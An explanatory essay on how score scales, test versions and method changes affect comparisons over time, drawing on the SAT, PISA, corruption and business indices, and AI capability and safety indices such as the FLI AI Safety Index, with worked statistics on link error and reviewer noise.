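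Publishers can also prepare replacement questions in advance. During the First World War, the developers of the US Army's intelligence test randomly assigned questions to several versions to make them about equally hard. Moses recounts that they checked the versions against real results and treated scores as interchangeable only between versions that passed. An AI publisher could write 500 questions at once, divide them randomly into five sets and use one set per edition.

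### The SAT's new centre

The College Board reports each part of the SAT on a scale from 200 to 800. In the test's early years, the Board set the average to 500 at every sitting, so a student's score depended on who else took the test that day. From the early 1940s, it linked new versions to a fixed scale on which 500 was the average of 10,654 students who took the test in April 1941.

Most of those students were applying to a few selective colleges. As many more people began taking the test, the verbal and mathematics averages fell by different amounts. By 1990 they were 422 and 475, yet many people still thought 500 was average on both.

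The top of the verbal scale had also become unreliable. On many versions, a perfect paper corresponded to only 760, 770 or 780, but the College Board had promised 800, so it stretched the top scores. A student who left out one of the 85 questions could then lose 30 or 40 points. Because the amount of stretching varied, scores above 700 weren't fully comparable between versions. An AI index that always gives its best company 100 would create the same problem.

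At the other end, about 1.5% of students would have scored below 200 on the verbal part if the scale had gone that low.

In April 1995 the College Board moved the average of both parts to 500, using 1,052,000 students who graduated in 1990 as the new reference group. Dorans lists which old and new scores correspond:

| Share of students with this score or higher | Verbal, old | Verbal, new | Mathematics, old | Mathematics, new |
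|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 760 | 750 | 750 |
| 10% | 570 | 640 | 650 | 640 |
| 50% | 420 | 500 | 470 | 500 |
| 90% | 280 | 360 | 310 | 360 |

Verbal scores rose by 70 or 80 points almost everywhere, so a straight-line conversion would have worked fairly well. In mathematics, low scores rose by up to 50 points while some high ones fell by 10. The conversion preserved the ranking of students who had taken the same version, except where rounding created ties.

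When a conversion isn't a straight line, analysts should convert individual scores before averaging them. For example, two students with old mathematics scores of 310 and 650 have an average of 480. Their converted scores, 360 and 640, average 500, but converting the old average directly gives about 510. The College Board published separate tables for converting averages.

The new scale also changed some comparisons between groups. The average gap between men and women in mathematics shrank from 43 points to 38 when the same answers were scored on the new scale. A newspaper that compared the 1994 gap with the 1996 gap could have reported progress when part of the difference came from the change of scale.

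The College Board kept the range of 200 to 800, which some measurement experts opposed because the old and new scales would look the same. To tell them apart, it printed an "R" next to new scores until 2001. It also ran a large information campaign. Critics still accused it of making the test easier, although the questions were as hard as before.

A review led by the statistician Samuel Wilks had advised against such a change in 1961. Wilks accepted that the 1941 group had lost its meaning but argued that any replacement would too, and that changing the scale would confuse people. This was reasonable while the averages were still about 475 and 495. By 1990 the verbal average was almost 80 points below the middle of the scale and the College Board was distorting top scores to fill the scale, so keeping it no longer guaranteed comparability.

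Dorans thinks of a score scale as infrastructure that needs occasional repair. Moses recommends monitoring whether scores are piling up at the top, middle or bottom of the scale and whether averages are drifting away from the centre. This would let a publisher plan a change before it has to improvise one at the ends of the scale.

### Link error in PISA

PISA sets the scale for each subject so that scores across OECD countries had an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 in the first edition that focused on that subject. To connect the 2022 mathematics test to earlier ones, the organisers took 74 of its 234 questions from those earlier tests. They first kept the old difficulty estimates for these questions, then made new estimates for some where the old ones no longer fitted pupils' answers.

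To check whether new questions measured the same skill as old ones, the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) compares a model in which all the questions measured one ability with a model in which the old and new questions measured different abilities. The one-ability model achieved 99.8% of the two-ability model's improvement in fit. The publisher of an AI index should run a similar check before linking versions, because a harder test of refusals may instead measure how well a model spots disguised requests.

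To estimate link error, PISA's analysts calculate each country's average in an earlier edition twice, once with the original question difficulties and once with difficulties estimated after later data came in. In simplified form,

link error = √(Σ (M₁ − M₂)² / G)

where M₁ and M₂ are a country's two averages and G is the number of countries. The published figures use a variant that limits the influence of unusual countries.

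In this method, the analysts align the two sets of results overall before comparing them, so the formula detects countries that move relative to the others but misses an error that raises or lowers every country's results equally.

PISA's link error between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points in reading, 3.33 in mathematics and 1.51 in science. A country's reading score therefore had to change by nearly eight points (1.96 × 3.93) to exceed what link error alone could plausibly produce, however many pupils took the test. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts a year of schooling at about 20 points, so a change of that size is almost two-fifths of a year.

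The latest changes are larger. Between 2022 and 2025, the average across 35 OECD countries fell by about 14 points in reading and nine in mathematics, while science stayed the same. Even if the newest links were as uncertain as those from 2015 to 2018, link error alone would be unlikely to explain either decline.

PISA doesn't always recalculate earlier results when its methods change. In 2015 it moved most testing to computers and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. The OECD left the earlier results unchanged and widened the margin of error for comparisons over time. This keeps the published record stable, but a wider margin of error doesn't remove a bias. If the new rule about unanswered questions raised scores in countries where many pupils ran out of time, part of that rise would remain in their trends.

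### A declared break in the Corruption Perceptions Index

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index combines surveys and expert assessments into a yearly score for how corrupt each country's public sector appears. Until 2011 the index ran from 0 (highly corrupt) to 10 (very clean) and relied on countries' ranks in each source, so a country's score could change because other countries' ratings changed.

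In 2012 Transparency International introduced a scale from 0 to 100 and a new formula for each source:

score = 45 + 20 × (x − m) / s

Here x is the country's value in the source, and m and s are the source's average and standard deviation in 2012. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 100 count as 100. Later editions keep the 2012 values of m and s, so the average can change over time, unlike with ordinary z-scores.

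Transparency International warned readers not to compare Corruption Perceptions Index scores from 2012 onwards with earlier ones. The warning was necessary because the new scale looks like the old one multiplied by ten. New Zealand scored 9.5 in 2011 and 90 in 2012, which could be misread as a five-point decline from 95. The two scores come from different methods, so comparing them can't show whether anything got worse.

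Ranks don't solve the problem either, because the index covered 183 countries in 2011 and 176 in 2012. The break ended a series that began in 1995, but the new series has since run almost as long. An AI index that is two or three years old has much less history to lose, so it makes sense to fix a poor scale early.

### When publishers rewrite past scores

A back-cast makes editions comparable, but it can also erase the scores originally published. The finance researchers Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner studied this problem in companies' environmental, social and governance ratings. They compared two copies of the same historical ratings from the data provider Refinitiv, downloaded at different times.

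Many past scores had changed between the downloads, enough to move companies into or out of the best-rated groups. Companies with higher ratings had performed better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but the three researchers found no such relationship in the original data. They also found that the rewriting was ongoing rather than a single correction.

Recalculating old scores with a better method is legitimate, and the study doesn't show that the provider set out to improve its record. But investors at the time could only have used the original ratings. Similarly, testing whether low safety scores predict AI incidents requires the scores that were public before the incidents, because later versions may reflect knowledge of what went wrong.

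With some methods, updating the goalposts also changes past scores. In the earlier example of Mazziotta and Pareto's index, a company with a raw value of 80 scored 120. If another company reaches 100 the next year and the publisher updates the goalposts to match, the first company's old score becomes 115. The publisher can avoid this by fixing the goalposts for several editions, or it can recalculate the old scores and keep both sets.

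### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised their ranks and changed laws to improve them, so even small changes in the method had political consequences.

Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th after 2006, mostly getting worse under one president and better under another. In 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile and suggested that politics might have influenced the changes in method, but later withdrew the suggestion. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the ranks with a constant method, and most of Chile's movement disappeared. An external review found no evidence that anyone had manipulated Chile's results, but the changes in method, though made in good faith,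 had still misled voters.

The data for some other countries did contain irregularities. In December 2020 the Bank published corrections:

| Country and edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 34 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16 | 16 |

China had also ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, so the altered data hid a fall of seven places. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank, reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the 2018 edition, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank ended the index the day it released the report.

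Publishing a series calculated with a constant method next to the official ranks would have helped in Chile's case but not in China's, where the data had been altered and a recalculation would have repeated the alteration. To catch altered data, outsiders need a record of who changed which value, when and on what evidence.

### Archives, version numbers and change logs

These cases suggest some rules for an AI index:

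1. Keep every edition online exactly as published, with its date, and put recalculated scores in a separate file. A reader should be able to tell that a company "scored 62 in the 2025 edition, or 55 by the 2027 method".
2. Store the raw evidence as well as the scores: the test questions, the models' answers, the version and settings of each model, the documents that judges read and each judge's grades. Without them, the publisher can't back-cast.
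3. Decide on changes before calculating what they do to the ranking, and record the date of the decision. A publisher that knows which companies a change will help can't easily show that it ignored this.
4. Score the latest edition with both methods whenever the method changes, and publish each company's two results. This shows at once how much of a jump comes from the method.
5. Log every change to a single value with the old value, the new one, the evidence, and the names of the person who made the change and the person who approved it. Changes that follow a complaint from a company need the same entry.
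6. State which editions readers may compare, over what range of scores and with what link error.

A version number can show some of this information. In a three-part number such as 3.1.2, the first part could change when the publisher declares a break, the second when it changes the method but provides a link, and the third when it only corrects data. Readers would then know that they need to convert scores from versions 3.0 and 3.1 before comparing them, and that scores from versions 2 and 3 shouldn't appear on the same line of a chart.

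An invented entry in a change log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.1.0, published 4 March 2027, replaces 3.0.2 |
| Change | Replaced 40 saturated refusal questions with harder ones and kept 60 as link items |
| Decision | 11 January 2027, before anyone had scored the new questions |
| Conversion | Old = 0.714 × new + 30, for old scores from 40 to 75 |
| Link error | 1.2 points on the old scale |
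| Not convertible | Two companies at the old maximum, now listed as "80 or more" |
| Files | Both sets of scores, all answers and the code for the conversion |

Some evidence can't be public, such as private test questions or documents a company shared in confidence. The publisher can give these to an outside archive and publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can later use the hashes to check that the archived files haven't changed since publication.

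## What happened when AI indices changed their questions

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist of what AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Most of the 17-point drop came from scoring different companies, though some companies also became more secretive. The team's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presented the drop as a decline in transparency.

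| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of evidence | The team's web search | Reports from the developers | Reports from 7 developers, web search for 6 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

### The rise in 2024

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept all 100 questions and the standard for earning a point, but they asked developers to submit reports, which could include facts that had never been public. These new facts added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

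The gain was real, since the team published the reports, but much of it came from asking developers directly for the first time, which a publisher can do only once. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 although the index assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions. OpenAI, also scored on the same model both times, gained one point.

### The fall in 2025 for the same companies

Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and the 2025 edition:

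| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
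| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average.)

The average for the nine returning companies fell by 6.1 points. The other 11.1 points of the overall drop came from changes in the list of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points. The five companies that dropped out averaged 62.6 in 2024 and raised that year's average by 2.6 points.

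Even the average fall of 6.1 points depends heavily on single companies. It would be 10.8 points without IBM and 2.3 without Mistral. The six companies present in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43, so by the index's count they still disclosed more in 2025 than in 2023.

The team also gathered evidence differently for two of the nine companies. All nine wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to compile the first version for Anthropic and Mistral. The average score of the seven that wrote their own reports both times fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

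The true decline was more than two points, because a company that stops answering questions has become less transparent, and leaving out Mistral also leaves out its switch from an open model to a closed one. The share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Still, outsiders can't find facts that a company has never published. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25. To see how much of this gap reflects real secrecy, Wan and colleagues looked at six questions that outsiders can answer from public material, such as whether a model has a change log. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5, a much smaller relative gap.

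### What the new questions changed

The changed questions affect the results even when the same companies are compared, because the team made several questions stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the final stages of development. In 2024 the 14 developers earned 89% of the points for capabilities, and in 2025 the nine returning companies earned 44%. Much of that drop presumably comes from the stricter standard.

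Other questions became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. They can also earn a point for a missing fact, such as energy use, by saying which supplier holds it. The total scores can't show how much the easier questions offset the harder ones.

The questions about computing power changed less, and scores on them also fell. The 14 developers earned 51% of these points in 2024, while the nine returning companies earned 30% in 2025. This is better evidence of a real decline, though the number of questions rose from seven to nine and the 2024 leader's departure also lowered the figure.

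The clearest evidence comes from facts that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Neither gave this information for its 2025 model. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate regress, so the cases don't show whether losses outnumbered gains across the index.

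Some losses of detail don't affect the score, because a vaguer answer can still earn the point. AI21 Labs used to give exact numbers for two types of chip, 768 of one and 2,048 of the other. In 2025 it said "about 1,500 processors" with a rough split between manufacturers.

Scoring only the nine unchanged questions would remove the effect of the new ones. Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers to these questions but didn't publish a total for them. If a fifth of the 81 answers (nine companies, nine questions) changed at random, with gains and losses equally likely, the total would typically move by about five percentage points. A fall of less than ten points would therefore be weak evidence of a decline. The nine questions also cover only a small part of what the index measures.

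A better check would be to score the nine companies' published 2024 reports on the 36 adapted questions by the 2025 standard. This would take 324 judgements, a quarter of the 1,300 the team made for the 2025 edition. The companies wrote those reports for the old questions, so they would lose some points for omitting details nobody had asked for. The result would probably understate the decline, but it would still narrow the range of plausible estimates.

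### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis keeps scores comparable by running existing models on the new tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The index measures capability instead of safety, but it faces the same problem of tests wearing out, only faster. It went through at least six versions in 2026:

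| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Replaced three older tests |
| 4.1 | June | Upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights |
| 4.1.1 | August | Upgraded the AI models that grade answers |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Added two office-work tests and removed a saturated science test |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Upgraded one test and replaced another |
| 5.0 | By early November | Nine tests in four equally weighted categories |

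The January change restored a good deal of headroom. The Decoder reported that the leading models scored up to 50 points, compared with 73 on the previous version. But of the three tests added then, only AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge, is still in version 5.0, slightly revised. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists a harder version of the second test, which covers physics, and the third no longer counts towards the index.

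In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a score of 63 for Claude Opus 5. A month later, when it announced version 4.3 of its index, it gave the same model 51. The firm had therefore rescored at least the leading models on the new version, and a reader who compared the two announcements could mistake the change for a 12-point loss of ability.

The gaps between models also changed. GPT-6 Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by four points on version 4.2 and by six points on version 4.3 three days later. A developer that advertises a new model's lead over an older one should therefore name the index version.

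Rescoring lets an index show a trend without a break. On its page for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis plots scores against the models' release dates. The models were all tested on the same version, including those released before it existed. When the firm adopts a new version, the whole curve of an index chart drawn this way changes, so it won't match a copy saved earlier.

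Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, stores the date of each set of scores and checks the index version before updating them. If the check fails, the update stops, so old and new scores can't end up in the same table unnoticed. Anyone who copies index scores into a spreadsheet should do the same.

An old model can get a new score only while it is still available, and developers retire their models. Harder tests can also push old models' scores to near the bottom of the scale. For example, GDP.pdf, one of the tests added in September, consists of questions about long documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. With 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, each answer has to meet about 13 on average. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only 26% of the tasks. At 95% it passes 52%, and at 70% about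 1%. This rule leaves stronger models room to improve without harder questions, but it gives weaker models scores so low that they are hard to tell apart.

Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, then released parts of version 5 early because the leading models were improving so fast. Releasing it in instalments gave readers better tests sooner but created three breaks (4.2, 4.3 and 5.0) instead of one. That is a reasonable trade for an index that people use to choose a model this month, but a safety index that people use to judge progress over years should have fewer, larger updates.

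### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, connects old and new tests statistically, so it doesn't need to run every model on every test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model based on item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In simplified form, the expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

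where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. The computer estimates all three from a large table of results with many empty cells.

Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks and that the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C is tested only on the new benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. A and C can now be compared, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

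The comparison depends entirely on B. If B had trained on the old benchmark's questions and its true capability was only 1, the new benchmark's difficulty would be 2 and C's capability would be 3. Such errors partly cancel out when many models have taken both tests, but the link is weak when only a few have. *Epoch AI*, an online summary, reports that scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, built with hundreds of mostly internal tests, aren't directly comparable with the public ones because so few results connect the two sets of tests.

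The formula doesn't set the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch AI set them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (at its medium setting) at 150, and planned to keep those scores roughly constant as it added benchmarks, according to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Fixing the scores of two models doesn't keep other models' scores constant. Suppose an index fixes one model's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, and estimates their raw capabilities at 1 and 3. A newer model with an estimated raw capability of 4 then scores 160. If new benchmarks lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.6 and leave the other two unchanged, the newer model's score rises to 167.5. The publisher should therefore archive each set of estimates, because scores can change even when the scale looks constant.

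The index, which its launch announcement called "saturation-proof", keeps working when individual benchmarks saturate because newer ones cover the top of the scale. But it still needs some benchmarks that the best models sometimes fail.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for other models. At 14 points a year, the two-point lead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) over o1 (142.7) equals about seven weeks of progress, but their 90% intervals overlap, so the lead could be due to chance. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) used the same scale to compare how long models had held first place, and found that GPT-4 had held it longest. No single benchmark could have supported that comparison, because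 the ones that challenged GPT-4 are too easy for current models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations. A safety index could use the same method, but it would probably need more than one scale. Scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise together, while the safety tests described earlier measure at least three different things, and each would need its own scale and set of overlapping tests.

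### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures progress in units that have no upper limit. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

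Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike an index score, an hour means the same thing in every edition, and readers can understand it without knowing anything about benchmarks.

But METR can measure a horizon well only if it has enough tasks longer than the horizon. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon would be about 27 hours with a β of 0.8 and about 40 hours with a β of 0.6. METR couldn't tell from these tasks which is right, because none is long enough for the model to fail half the time.

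In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also recalculated the horizons of earlier models so that the trend wouldn't mix results from the two sets. In February it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the estimate was very noisy because the model had nearly exhausted even the larger set. The ends of that interval are four doublings apart, which is more than two years of progress at the rate found in 2025.

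Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR has to know how long people take to do them. Having three people each do 30 tasks of 40 hours would take 3,600 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. A publisher that can't afford this should report a lower limit, such as "more than 16 hours", once a model passes most of the longest tasks.

### SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

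SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates AI companies' policies for managing severe risks. It began in October 2024 with a scale from 0 to 5. When Anthropic replaced some precise commitments in its safety policy with vaguer ones that month, SaferAI lowered the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9. Because the scale stayed the same, readers could tell that the lower rating reflected the change in policy.

In 2025 SaferAI moved to percentages and more detailed criteria, and gave Anthropic 35%. Because the criteria changed along with the scale, the difference between this score and the earlier 1.9 out of 5, or 38%, isn't evidence of another small decline.

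The new scale has plenty of room at the top. SaferAI's 2025 evaluation scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored only 52%. That figure is useful because it separates improvements that some company has already made from those that nobody has tried.

SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. When it changes its criteria, it has an advantage over the transparency index because it relies mainly on public documents. It can score every archived version of a company's policy by the newest criteria without asking the company for information. Doing so would separate the effects of changes in the policy from the effects of changes in the criteria.

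Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to score leading AI companies on how well they were preparing for extreme risks, and last updated it in September 2025. Its scores have stayed the same since then while the companies have released new models and revised their policies, so a new visitor could easily mistake an old score for a current one. An index that is no longer updated should show the date of the last assessment next to every score.

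## Reporting a change and judging whether it is real

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index came out four times between December 2024 and July 2026, so readers can now look for trends. The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that the index can track how each company's practices change. But few of the differences between the last two editions are large enough to show that a company changed.

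| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
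| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the six in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the others from the scorecards published with the later editions.

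By July 2026, the average of all companies had almost returned to its 2024 level, while the average of the six companies included in every edition was still 0.38 points above that level. The institute has added one company in each new edition and dropped none, and every newcomer came last in its first edition.

The method changed as well:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
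|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reviewers kept from the previous edition | – | 5 | 6 | 6 |

(The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a two-page summary of the July 2025 edition, gives 34 indicators, but the full list has 33.)

The six companies' average rose most, by 0.32 points, between the first two editions, when the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33. Later changes to the indicators were smaller. In December 2025 the institute dropped two security tests and added four indicators, one of which records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. In July 2026 it added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

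The grade scale stayed the same across all four editions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives each letter grade the same number as the summaries of the other three editions do.

### How the panel graded in July 2026

The institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the seven reviewers the same day. The reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise. The institute then averaged the grades within each domain and averaged the six domain results.

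The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers choose their own weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical, and it uses fixed standards so that expectations are the same whatever a company's size or country. It keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid.

The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little. It also says that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grades consistent across reviewers and domains. One reviewer added that the Current Harms domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm," because benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

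The institute could publish how many reviewers graded each domain and how much their grades varied without revealing who gave which grade. Both figures would help readers judge whether a change is real.

### Letters that change when the score hardly does

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers graded each domain, they gave OpenAI 30 grades, and lowering three of those by a single step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the score by that much.

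Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points, more than twice as much as OpenAI, and kept its C. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 and kept its D-. The trend row in the July scorecard shows a downward arrow for OpenAI and no arrow for the other two, because the arrows show changes in letter grade.

All 30 overall grades in the first table fit one rule: the institute rounds a score down to the nearest letter value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so 2.28 becomes a C. If it rounded to the closest value instead, six of the nine grades in July 2026 would be different. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would still have a C+, and only Mistral would fail. (In one passage, the July report does give OpenAI a C+ next to the score of 2.28.)

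Two of the edition's main findings therefore depend on the rounding rule: no company scored above a C+, and three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding down is a legitimate choice, but readers should know how it affects these findings.

The letter grades also cover unequal ranges. Most cover 0.3 or 0.4 points, but an F runs from 0 up to 0.7, so Mistral could double its score to 0.66 and still get an F.

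### The floor in Existential Safety

The scorecard gives domain results only as letters, so a further decline by any of the six companies with an F for Existential Safety would show only in the overall score. The decline would lower that score by less than 0.12 points, because an F means an average below 0.7 and Existential Safety is one of six domains.

The F grade also hides improvements. Meta and xAI both got an F, although reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with the risks of advanced AI, whereas they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

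*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible for existential safety. That statement would still have been accurate in July 2026 even if all three companies had become much less careful.

The share of companies with an F in this domain rose from half in December 2024 to two thirds in July 2026, but this is because the later edition graded more companies. Among the six companies in both editions, the same three (Meta, xAI and Z.ai) got an F each time.

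Publishing each domain's average to two decimal places would take almost no extra work and would show movement within the F range. But once every reviewer gives a company an F, the average is 0, and only a lower grade or a more detailed scale would show changes within that range.

### How large a change has to be

Different reviewers would give the same company somewhat different grades, so a score can move by chance when the panel grades again. The institute doesn't publish the spread of its reviewers' grades, and the following estimate rests on assumed values. Suppose that grades for the same company and domain have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that five reviewers grade each of the six domains and that all their errors are independent. The standard error of an overall score is then

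SE = 0.6 / √(5 × 6) = 0.11

and the standard error of the difference between two editions is

SE_change = √2 × 0.11 = 0.155

By the usual 95% standard, a change has to exceed 1.96 × 0.155, or about 0.30 points, to stand out from chance.

Only DeepSeek, which fell by 0.55, and xAI, which fell by 0.52, moved by more than the 0.30 threshold between December 2025 and July 2026. Z.ai's fall of 0.24, Meta's rise of 0.22 and OpenAI's fall of 0.03 were all below it. With eight companies to compare, there is a 34% chance that at least one would cross the threshold by chance even if none had changed. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 0.42, which the falls for DeepSeek and xAI still exceed.

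The letter grades are even less reliable than the scores. A company whose true score stayed at exactly 2.3 would get different letters in two editions about half the time. If its true score stayed in the middle of a band 0.3 points wide, its letter would still differ about 30% of the time.

### What a change of reviewers does

The errors are probably not independent, because a lenient reviewer is likely to be lenient in every domain. Suppose the spread of 0.6 has two parts: a personal leniency with a standard deviation of 0.4, which affects all of a reviewer's grades, and a separate error of 0.45 in each grade. If k of the five reviewers are replaced between editions, the standard error of a change is

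SE_change = √(2 × 0.45² / 30 + 2k × 0.4² / 25)

| Reviewers replaced | Change needed to stand out |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| One of five | 0.32 |
| All five | 0.55 |

When the same panel scores both editions, each reviewer's leniency affects both scores equally and so cancels out of the change. An entirely new panel may be more or less lenient, so even DeepSeek's fall would be only just large enough to count as real. Keeping the same reviewers helps only if their standards don't change between editions.

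Scoring more companies doesn't reduce this problem, because a stricter panel lowers all their scores together. The average score of the eight companies in both of the last two editions fell by 0.16 points, from 1.56 to 1.39. Between those editions, two reviewers left and one joined. If every member graded every domain, this change in the panel alone could plausibly move the average by up to 0.18 points in either direction.

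However, a generally stricter panel would have lowered all eight companies' scores by similar amounts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores hardly moved, Meta's rose, and xAI and DeepSeek account for about four fifths of the total fall. The scores would better fit a panel that had become stricter only with companies that disclose little.

DeepSeek's scores of 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47 are hard to explain by changes in its conduct. The company had no published safety framework in any of the three editions. The July 2026 findings mostly describe missing evidence, and reviewers disagreed about how to treat it. In the Governance and Accountability domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Because of such disagreements, the spread for these companies may be well above 0.6. If it were 1.0, the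 threshold under independent errors would be 0.51, barely below the drops in DeepSeek's and xAI's scores.

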